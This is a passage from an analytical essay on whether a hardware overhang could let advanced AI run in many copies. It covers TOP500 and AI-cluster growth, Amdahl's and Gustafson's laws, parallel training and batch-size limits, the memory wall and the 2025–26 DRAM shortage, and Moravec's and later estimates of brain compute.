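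TOP500 blames this on the AI boom rather than a slowdown in technology, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). It says the largest cloud companies are buying so much that memory and other components have become hard to get, and that growth has moved from scientific machines to "AI factories". That is plausible, but a shortage of new entries is weak evidence for it. TOP500 (2020) had already reported the smallest number of new entries since 1993 in its November 2020 list, two years before ChatGPT. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) found new machines weak in both cores and speed a year before the latest record. Laboratories seem to have been replacing their machines more slowly for some time, and they now also face competition for chips.

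Figures for AI data centres are much better evidence. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 of the largest, and ITPro gives their combined capacity as 15.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100 chips. (Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure, over 15 million, but describes it as the capacity of the whole world.) Two sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, account for 2.12 million of these. LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, is equal to about 56,000 H100s at the speed per chip that Eagle reaches in HPL, and Eagle itself has 14,400. Both are much smaller than the largest AI sites.

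Eagle is also one of the few commercial AI clusters on the list. Owners of such clusters have little reason to take part, because HPL measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI companies rarely need, and a run can occupy the whole machine for hours that they could use or sell. Some companies may also prefer not to publish how much hardware they have.

The best historical series for AI clusters is in the 2025 paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for which Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They found that the speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 per year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 per year, which multiplies to about 2.5. The power that the leading system needed doubled every year, and the cost of its hardware grew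 by a factor of 1.9 per year.

The largest system in Pilz and his colleagues' data in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. By the TOP500's counting method, its GPUs alone would have about 26 million cores, nearly twice as many as LineShine. If the trends held until 2030, the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Pilz and his colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the growth rates are more reliable than any total derived from the data.

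The flattening of core counts since 2016 therefore applies to scientific computers, not AI clusters. The number of chips in AI clusters grew by a factor of 1.6 per year, doubling about every 18 months, which is close to the pace at which the TOP500 leaders added cores between 2004 and 2016. This growth doesn't show whether AI companies have any capacity to spare.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

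Having 13.8 million cores is one thing and using them on a single task is another. The formula in the last section for a program of which only a part runs faster goes back to an argument that Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made in 1967. For a share *p* of the work divided among *n* cores, it gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

For very large machines the law is surprisingly strict. This is what LineShine's 13,789,440 cores could achieve with different serial shares:

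| Serial share of the work | Speed-up | Share of the machine put to use |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1,000 | 0.007% |
| One millionth | 932,000 | 7% |
| One ten-millionth | 5.8 million | 42% |
| One hundred-millionth | 12.1 million | 88% |

If one millionth of a program's work is serial, 93% of LineShine's capacity is wasted, and half as many cores would run the program almost as fast, at 873,000 times the speed of one core. To use half of LineShine's capacity, a program can have at most about one second of serial work in every 160 days of single-core work.

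Yet TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak in HPL. John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explained in 1988 how such results are possible. He and his colleagues had run three scientific simulations more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, a speedup that many people thought Amdahl's law ruled out in practice. Gustafson pointed out that the law assumes a problem of fixed size, whereas people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. A weather service with a hundred times the computing power will probably divide the atmosphere into smaller cells and still spend a few hours on tomorrow's forecast. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part stays much the same.

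Let *q* be the share of the *running time on the large machine* in which all *n* cores are busy. One core would need *n* times as long for that part, so

speed-up = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *n*.

If the serial part takes a millionth of the running time on all of LineShine's 13.8 million cores, the speed-up is 13,789,426, which is 14 less than the number of cores. Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-up, but it measures the serial part as a share of the total work, which here is less than a ten-trillionth.

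HPL follows Gustafson's pattern, because each machine's owner may choose how many equations to solve. TOP500 lists a problem with 37.6 million equations for LineShine. Solving it requires about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which takes about four and a half hours at LineShine's measured speed. A single LineShine core would need about 7,000 years, so nobody would run a problem this large on one core.

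In a hardware overhang, whether Amdahl's or Gustafson's law applies depends on how people use the extra chips. Gustafson's reply holds if a developer uses ten times as many chips to train a larger network on more data. Amdahl's limit applies if the developer wants to train the same network in a tenth of the time, but it hardly affects running separate copies of a finished system.

### How developers divide the training of a neural network

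In each step of training, the computers process a batch of examples and work out a correction to every parameter. Together these corrections are called the gradient. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so developers can divide the work only within a step. They do this in three main ways, which they usually combine.

- In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the network and process different examples from the batch. At the end of the step they average their gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. For a network with 70 billion parameters the gradient takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and the groups must combine theirs at every step.
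- In tensor parallelism, the chips share the multiplications within one layer of the network. If a table of parameters has 8,192 columns, each of eight chips can take 1,024. The chips must combine their partial results several times per layer, so developers normally keep this kind of splitting within one server or one tightly connected rack.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers, and examples pass from one chip to the next as on an assembly line. Less data needs to move, but the later chips have nothing to do at the start of a step while the line fills up, and the first ones wait at the end.

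If a pipeline has *s* stages and the batch passes through it in *m* portions, each stage is idle for a share (*s* − 1)/(*m* + *s* − 1) of the step. With 16 stages, this share is 48% for 16 portions and 9% for 150. Developers can reduce the idle time further by giving each chip several short groups of layers from different parts of the network.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a 2024 report from Meta, describes how the company combined the three methods. For its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta used tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, a pipeline of 16 stages and 128 parallel copies, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 H100s. TOP500 would count their units as 2.2 million cores. The GPUs achieved 41% of their theoretical speed, compared with 43% when Meta used half as many GPUs and the same batch size, so doubling the number of GPUs reduced efficiency only slightly at that scale.

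Developers can repeat this only so many times. Each batch contained 2,048 sequences of text, so each of the 128 copies processed 16. With 2,048 copies, on 262,144 GPUs, each copy would have only one sequence, and 15 of its 16 pipeline stages would be idle at any moment. To use more chips well, developers have to enlarge the batch or split each example's calculation into smaller pieces, and both methods become less effective as the batch or the number of pieces grows.

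### How large can a batch usefully be?

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. Averaging over more examples makes the estimate more accurate, as a bigger sample does for an opinion poll, but once it is accurate enough, further examples hardly improve the step. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on this in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, published in 2018. They trained networks to the same level of performance with batches of different sizes and found that the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* roughly obey

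(*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> − 1) × (*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1,

where *S*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of steps that can suffice with enormous batches, and *E*<sub>min</sub> the smallest number of examples that can suffice with tiny ones. The critical batch size is *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. With a batch nine times larger, it takes only 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but ten times the minimum number of examples. The developer pays for five times as much computing in order to finish in a little over half as many steps.

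*S*<sub>min</sub> is like the serial part in Amdahl's law, since no number of chips can reduce the steps below it. McCandlish and his colleagues also showed how to predict the critical size, usually to within a factor of about ten, from how much the gradients of individual examples differ. The critical size varied enormously between tasks, from small for recognising handwritten digits to millions for a system that played the video game Dota 2, and it tended to grow during training.

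Those experiments are old, and most used small networks. Later work on language models is fairly encouraging for developers who want to use more chips. In their 2024 paper *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the critical batch size hardly depends on model size and mainly depends on the amount of training data, growing roughly with its square root. If that holds at larger scales, a run with 100 times the data can use batches ten times as large, and so about ten times as many parallel copies, but it also needs ten times as many steps.

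In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), William Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured the critical batch size during training. It was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. They therefore started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. A model with one billion parameters reached a slightly better result than before in 43% fewer steps, so some of the apparent limit on batch size had come from using one size throughout.

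### When moving data takes longer than calculating

Chips also lose time when they wait for numbers from memory or from other chips. This can slow a supercomputer severely. LineShine also leads TOP500's ranking for HPCG, a benchmark that does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, but its 22 petaFLOP/s there is only 1% of its HPL speed. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, using each number many times, so they resemble HPL much more than HPCG.

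When developers spread a training run over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every number it receives. Suppose *N* chips multiply two square tables with *n* rows each, and every chip computes one square block of the result. Each chip then performs *n*<sup>3</sup>/*N* multiplications and needs 2*n*<sup>2</sup>/√*N* numbers, which is *n*/(2√*N*) multiplications per number. With 100 times as many chips, each chip does a tenth as much arithmetic per number. Eventually the connections between chips can't deliver numbers fast enough to keep the chips busy. Each message also has a fixed delay, however short the message is, and a network with many layers needs many messages one after the other. If a run takes a million steps and no step can take less than one second, it lasts at least about 11.6 days on any number of chips.

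Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph built these effects into a model of training in their 2024 paper *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. They assumed a three-month run on hardware like that of the time. Developers could keep the chips busy in runs of up to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run when they wrote. As runs grew beyond that, the chips would spend more of their time waiting, and a run of more than about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP would be impossible even at very low efficiency.

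Performing 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months would take about 3.2 million H100s running at 40% of full speed. Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, which are separate sites, together now have two-thirds of that capacity. Newer chips also have faster connections than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed as their baseline. They wrote that larger batches, or networks with fewer but wider layers, could raise the limit, though it is uncertain how far either would work without making the models worse. Their result is best read as an estimate of where difficulties begin for present methods.

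Other researchers have tried to make the chips communicate less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a method called DiLoCo in 2023. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of the network for hundreds of steps before combining the changes. With eight groups, a small language model performed as well as with ordinary training, and the groups exchanged 500 times less data. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that the method still worked for models with up to ten billion parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines on three continents.

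Such methods weaken the rule that scattered machines are useful for running a system but hardly for training one, though for now mainly for data centres. Several large sites with fast chips could share one training run over ordinary long-distance links, which would raise *C*<sub>max</sub>, the most computing a developer could soon put into a single run. Millions of home computers would still help little with a large model, because each group of machines in DiLoCo needs enough memory for a complete copy of the network and its training data structures, and must be fast enough not to hold up the others.

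## How have memory capacity and its price changed?

Forecasters who count only operations per second assume there will be enough memory to match. Hans Moravec, to whom Shulman and Sandberg attributed one version of the hardware argument, gave a reason for this assumption. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he claimed that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed at about one byte for every instruction per second throughout the history of computing.

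He cited round figures as evidence. The first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations per second. Supercomputers had reached a billion bytes and a billion calculations per second by 1990, and a trillion of each by the late 1990s.

Dividing a computer's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it needs to go through its whole memory once. A machine with one megabyte for every million instructions per second takes about one second. Moravec thought customers kept machines near this value by asking whether their next dollar should buy speed or memory. His example was the early Apple Macintoshes, which all ran at half a million instructions per second. The 1984 model, with an eighth of a megabyte, seemed fast but could run only small programs. A version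 with half a megabyte ran larger programs at a tolerable speed, and the last model, with four megabytes, was intolerably slow.

### Did memory keep pace with speed?

The table tests the claim on eight machines that have led the TOP500 list. Total memory is the number of nodes multiplied by the memory in each node. The node figures for the five newest machines come from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), which compares LineShine with earlier leaders. The figures for the other three come from the builders' specifications.

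| Machine | List | Memory | Speed on HPL | Bytes per FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 0.465 terabytes | 1.07 teraFLOP/s | 0.43 |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 10.24 terabytes | 35.9 teraFLOP/s | 0.29 |
| Sequoia | June 2012 | 1.57 petabytes | 16.3 petaFLOP/s | 0.096 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 1.31 petabytes | 93.0 petaFLOP/s | 0.014 |
| Fugaku | November 2020 | 5.09 petabytes | 442 petaFLOP/s | 0.012 |
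| Frontier | June 2022 | 9.63 petabytes | 1.102 exaFLOP/s | 0.0087 |
| El Capitan | November 2025 | 5.90 petabytes | 1.809 exaFLOP/s | 0.0033 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 13.06 petabytes | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 0.0059 |

In the 29 years from ASCI Red to LineShine, memory grew 28,000-fold, doubling about every two years, while speed grew two-million-fold, doubling about every 17 months. Memory per FLOP/s therefore fell by a factor of 73. To have one byte of memory per FLOP/s, LineShine would need about 2,200 petabytes, 170 times what it has.

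Most of LineShine's memory is much slower than HBM. Each of its 45,360 processors has 32 gigabytes of HBM and 256 gigabytes of DDR, the ordinary kind of memory used in laptops and servers, so only 1.45 of the machine's 13 petabytes are HBM. El Capitan has less than half as much memory in total, but all of it is HBM.

Moravec, however, counted instructions, which are only roughly comparable with FLOP. An instruction is a single step of a program, such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. On a small computer of the early 1980s, multiplying two numbers with fractional parts could take dozens of instructions. On a LineShine core, a single instruction can start 64 multiplications and 64 additions. If each core completes one instruction per clock tick, ASCI Red had 0.32 bytes of memory for every instruction per second, and LineShine has 0.61. These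 values are rough, because real cores may complete more or fewer instructions per tick, but they do not suggest a decline.

Moravec's rule has thus held up surprisingly well for the quantity he measured. It fails for arithmetic, which neural networks mainly need, and AI chips are further from it than any machine in the table. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.00008 bytes per FLOP/s. Moravec allowed for such exceptions, noting that processors for sound and video do many more instructions per second for each byte.

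### The memory wall

A memory's capacity is the amount of data it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can deliver to the processor. For AI, bandwidth is often the tighter limit. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee introduced the term "memory wall" in 1995 for the point at which processors are so much faster than memory that programs spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

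Amir Gholami and colleagues applied the idea to AI in their 2024 paper *AI and Memory Wall*. They found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of DRAM, the type of chip used for nearly all working memory, grew by a factor of only 1.6 every two years. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of about 59,000 and bandwidth by a factor of about 110.

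Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of eight terabytes per second, and does about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. To stay busy, it must therefore perform

(2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>) / (8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 280 operations

on every byte it fetches. A language model that writes for a single user gets nowhere near this. For each token, the chip fetches every parameter and performs about two operations with it, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so it does one operation per byte. With 70 billion parameters, fetching takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.06. The chip can write at most 57 tokens per second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle for more than 99% of the time.

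Operators get round this by serving many users at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for the next token in every conversation. With about 280 conversations, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching, and the chip would write about 16,000 tokens per second instead of 57. In practice it writes fewer, because it must also store and fetch working data for each conversation. A chip with little memory can't hold enough conversations to make good use of its arithmetic capacity.

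Memory bandwidth limits training less, because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once with each set of parameters. The memory wall therefore matters more for an overhang in the running sense than in the training sense. It also makes much existing memory less useful than its capacity suggests. A LineShine processor could hold the same 70-billion-parameter model in its DDR, but that memory delivers only about 0.25 terabytes per second to each processor, so one user would get fewer than two tokens per second.

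Epoch AI uses the combined HBM bandwidth of AI chips as a rough measure of the world's capacity to run AI models. It estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second (range 68 to 75 million), and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year (range 4.0 to 4.5), doubling about every six months. The total includes all chips shipped, some of which may never go into service.

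Epoch AI's figure of 70 million terabytes per second equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s, and it also allows a rough estimate of capacity. An H100 has 24 gigabytes of HBM for each terabyte per second, and a B300 has 36. If most chips fall between these two ratios, the total is 1,700 to 2,500 petabytes of HBM, over a thousand times as much as LineShine has. The total is very large because there are so many AI chips, even though each has little memory for its speed.

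### The long fall in prices

For most of the history of computing, memory became cheaper so fast that forecasters had little reason to worry about it. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020) analysed prices that the computer scientist John McCallum had collected for 1957 to 2018. After adjustment for inflation, the price per gigabyte fell by about 36% a year, or tenfold every five years. From 2010 onwards it fell by only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold fall would take 14 years. A second set of prices, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, shows a similar slowdown, to 12% a year. AI Impacts could not establish whether the two sets were independent, so the second may add little evidence of a slowdown.

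The slowdown is partly due to physical limits. A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a capacitor that is too small holds too little charge for the chip to read reliably. Manufacturers have therefore found it harder to shrink memory cells than the transistors that do arithmetic.

The slowdown greatly affects the delay model, in which a fixed budget runs 1,024 copies after 20 years if price-performance doubles every two years. If memory prices fell at the old rate of 36% a year, a dollar would buy about 7,500 times as much memory after 20 years, which is more than the 1,024-fold improvement the model assumes. At 15% a year, a dollar would buy only 26 times as much. If memory made up half the cost of the first copy, the budget would then run about 50 copies, and memory would account for nearly all of their cost.

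These figures apply only to ordinary memory. McCallum recorded advertised retail prices, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues his series with the cheapest offer on Amazon each month. HBM has no public market price. Its makers sell it to chip companies under confidential contracts, so the Stanford series relies on scattered estimates by analysts.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

In early 2023 the industry had too much memory. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts inventories in the first quarter of that year at 31 weeks' worth. By late 2025, companies building AI data centres were ordering more memory than manufacturers could supply.

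The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce tracks contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. In October 2025, it raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Prices actually rose 45–50%, and TrendForce then expected another 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, gives further increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. If the first-quarter forecast was about right, contract prices rose roughly sevenfold in one year. If prices then fell by 15% a year, the pace of decline since 2010, they would take 12 years to return to their earlier level.

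Retail prices show much the same pattern. Tom's Hardware found a 32-gigabyte set of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary memory, for $459 ($14.34 per gigabyte), a year after the same set sold for $90 ($2.81 per gigabyte). The older DDR4 has become even more expensive. According to Notebookcheck, TrendForce put the average contract price of a one-gigabyte DDR4 chip at $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times the price in June 2016. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated that memory prices had returned to 2007 levels, according to TechSpot.

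Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI* describes a server with eight AI chips that has 1.6 terabytes of HBM and about three terabytes of DDR5, whereas a typical server without AI chips has less than one terabyte of memory in total. Making a gigabyte of HBM can also take up to four times as many wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips) as making a gigabyte of DDR5. The AI server may therefore use as much factory capacity as about 9.4 terabytes of DDR5, enough for more than nine typical servers.

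AI companies already buy so much of the world's HBM that they could get almost no more by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that these companies could get more logic chips by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. To supply more HBM, manufacturers have to build new production lines or convert those that make ordinary DRAM. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new lines at SK Hynix, a South Korean company that is one of only three HBM suppliers.

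Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the cost of components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The ranges for the two estimates (42–62% and 54–73%) overlap if every component's cost was at an unfavourable extreme. But the share almost certainly rose, because spending on HBM grew by about $20 billion between 2024 and 2025, two-thirds of the increase in spending on all components. For whole data centres, Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024.

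Chip designers may respond by using less memory per chip. ITHome also reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips. The customers Moravec described faced the same choice between speed and memory, and current prices favour speed.

### How long do suppliers expect it to last?

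Price rises have begun to slow. *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports TrendForce's forecast that ordinary DRAM prices will rise a further 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. Price ceilings in long-term contracts now cover nearly half of all purchases, and PC and phone makers have almost reached the limit of what they can pay.

The manufacturers nevertheless expect a long shortage:

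- In July 2026 Samsung expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung*. The company was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding contracts of several years.
- SK Hynix said in October that the shortage could last through 2030. It had already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports.
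- Both companies are investing more in factories, but Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, notes that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how soon new capacity can open.

The newspaper Nikkei Asia reported in April that supply would meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027, a forecast that has been widely repeated. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applies it to HBM, while Chee (2026), in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*, applies it to memory in general. Both add that output would have to grow by 12% a year to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint expects 7.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because if 12% a year were enough, two years of growth at 7.5% would leave supply at about 92% of demand. The 60% must therefore refer to something else or be wrong.

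The suppliers' forecasts also deserve caution. Companies negotiating long contracts benefit when customers expect a shortage, and TrendForce's forecast for a quarter that had already begun was less than half the actual increase. Investors seem doubtful too. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes their worry that spending on AI data centres could end in oversupply, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak.

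SK Hynix's accounts support the view that prices could fall a long way. Ganglani gives its third-quarter operating profit as 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. Revenue was about five times operating costs, so most of the present price must be due to scarcity. The slow decline in prices since 2010 may be a better guide to the 2030s than 2026 prices are, though that decline was much slower than the one in Moravec's time.

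### Would there be enough memory for an overhang?

If powerful AI software arrived in 2027, the memory shortage would prevent its developer from quickly buying memory for millions of extra copies, because manufacturers have sold much of their output in advance. But the owners of existing AI chips could load the software onto them in place of older models, so there could be an overhang in the running sense even during a severe shortage. The shortage would mainly slow the growth in copies after the initial jump.

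The initial jump may still be smaller than a forecast based on arithmetic capacity alone suggests. If *M* is the total sufficiently fast memory and *m* the amount each copy needs, the number of copies that can run is the smaller of *H*/*h* and *M*/*m*. A forecaster who assumes one byte per FLOP/s would overestimate *M* by a factor of 170 for a machine like LineShine and about 12,000 for a cluster of H100s. How much this error affects the forecast depends on *m*, which is smaller if copies share one set of parameters.

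Home computers and phones will probably add less to the stock of machines that can hold a capable model than past trends suggest. Maruccia reports that some manufacturers have started selling consumer machines with lower performance because parts are scarce. Households that keep an old computer, or buy a new one with eight gigabytes of memory instead of 16, add little to that stock.

Memory is most likely to become cheap and sit idle if investors' returns from AI are disappointing for some years. Factories planned during the boom would then open just as demand fell, which could cause a glut like that of early 2023, but larger. This is close to Sandberg's case in which software arrives late. But manufacturers would also cut investment in a slump, so the surplus might not last until the software arrived.

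## When did computers reach the brain's estimated capacity, and what followed?

Hans Moravec's 1998 estimate is the best known of the early estimates that use the brain as a stand-in for advanced AI, and it included dates that can now be checked.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is comparatively simple and robot-vision programs already did much the same job. About 100 million neurons turn the image into signals on a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene. The retina seems to process about ten such images per second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

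10<sup>6</sup> detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. That makes 100 terabytes.

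The estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without simulating any of them.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but an adult human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about three million MIPS. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998), printed by the same journal, Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons, of which the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded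 that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a ratio smaller than Moravec's makes the figure too large. His better argument for a higher figure was that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network, unlike the flat retina. He counted signals between small groups of cortical neurons and arrived at 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec had also raised his own estimate over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled estimating 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the 1970s by comparing the brain's switching operations with a computer's. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>.

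Moravec offered chess as an independent check. He put Deep Blue's chess playing at the equivalent of about three million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so a close match between the two supported the estimate. But the match is the only evidence for the figure of one thirtieth. The later experiment with Stockfish also showed that good software can play at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS. By the same reasoning, that would put a whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS, which suggests that the match measured the quality of the software at least as much as the power of the brain.

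### Which researcher's computer sets the pace?

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS. Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match a brain within ten years, and home computers to follow before 2030. He didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

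Moravec also had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. General computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) blamed shrinking budgets. AI laboratories used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 computers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade, and each was about as fast as the last. Once prices could hardly go lower, the computing power available to AI began to double every year.

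Hanson asked whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one that any AI researcher could use. In the first case, funders could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. In the second, Moravec had to show how large that computer had been before 1990. Hanson believed that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. He had tried his own robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, the speed of two desktop workstations.

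Hanson pressed him, and Moravec answered with a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation, which does 100 MIPS in the first year. The cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Moravec then gave the same computer budget to fewer and fewer people:

| Researchers | Computer for each, relative to a workstation | Hardware is sufficient in |
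|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 | year 14 |

He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years, because much of the work is trial and error and depends on luck. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked its main component, a formula for how discoveries depend on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop work at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

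They were discussing whether there would be an overhang, although neither used the word. With ten researchers, the first AI costs $10 million a year to run, and Moravec expected a wait of several years before many people could afford one. With a thousand, the first AI runs on a $100,000 workstation, and the AI laboratories alone already have a thousand of those. In 1998 the second case was much closer to the truth. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS available, while the best supercomputers were several thousand times as fast. Today AI companies own the largest clusters, so a discovery made on a desktop computer is no longer the obvious way for human-level AI to begin.

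Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec considered this a giant mistake, because most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Modern AI has needed both, as he argued, though the knowledge came from training on huge amounts of text and images rather than from the robots he had hoped for.

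### Three later estimates

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered emulating a scanned brain in software. This would not require understanding how the brain produces intelligence, but it might require a great deal of detail. So they listed 11 levels of detail, from a few hundred functional modules down to quantum states, and estimated the requirements for each level where they could.

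Joseph Carlsmith's question was how much computing is enough to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not the program resembles a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts what neurons and synapses do and assigns a number of FLOP to each event.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did.
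- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If a FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain can't be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.
- The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, starts from how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

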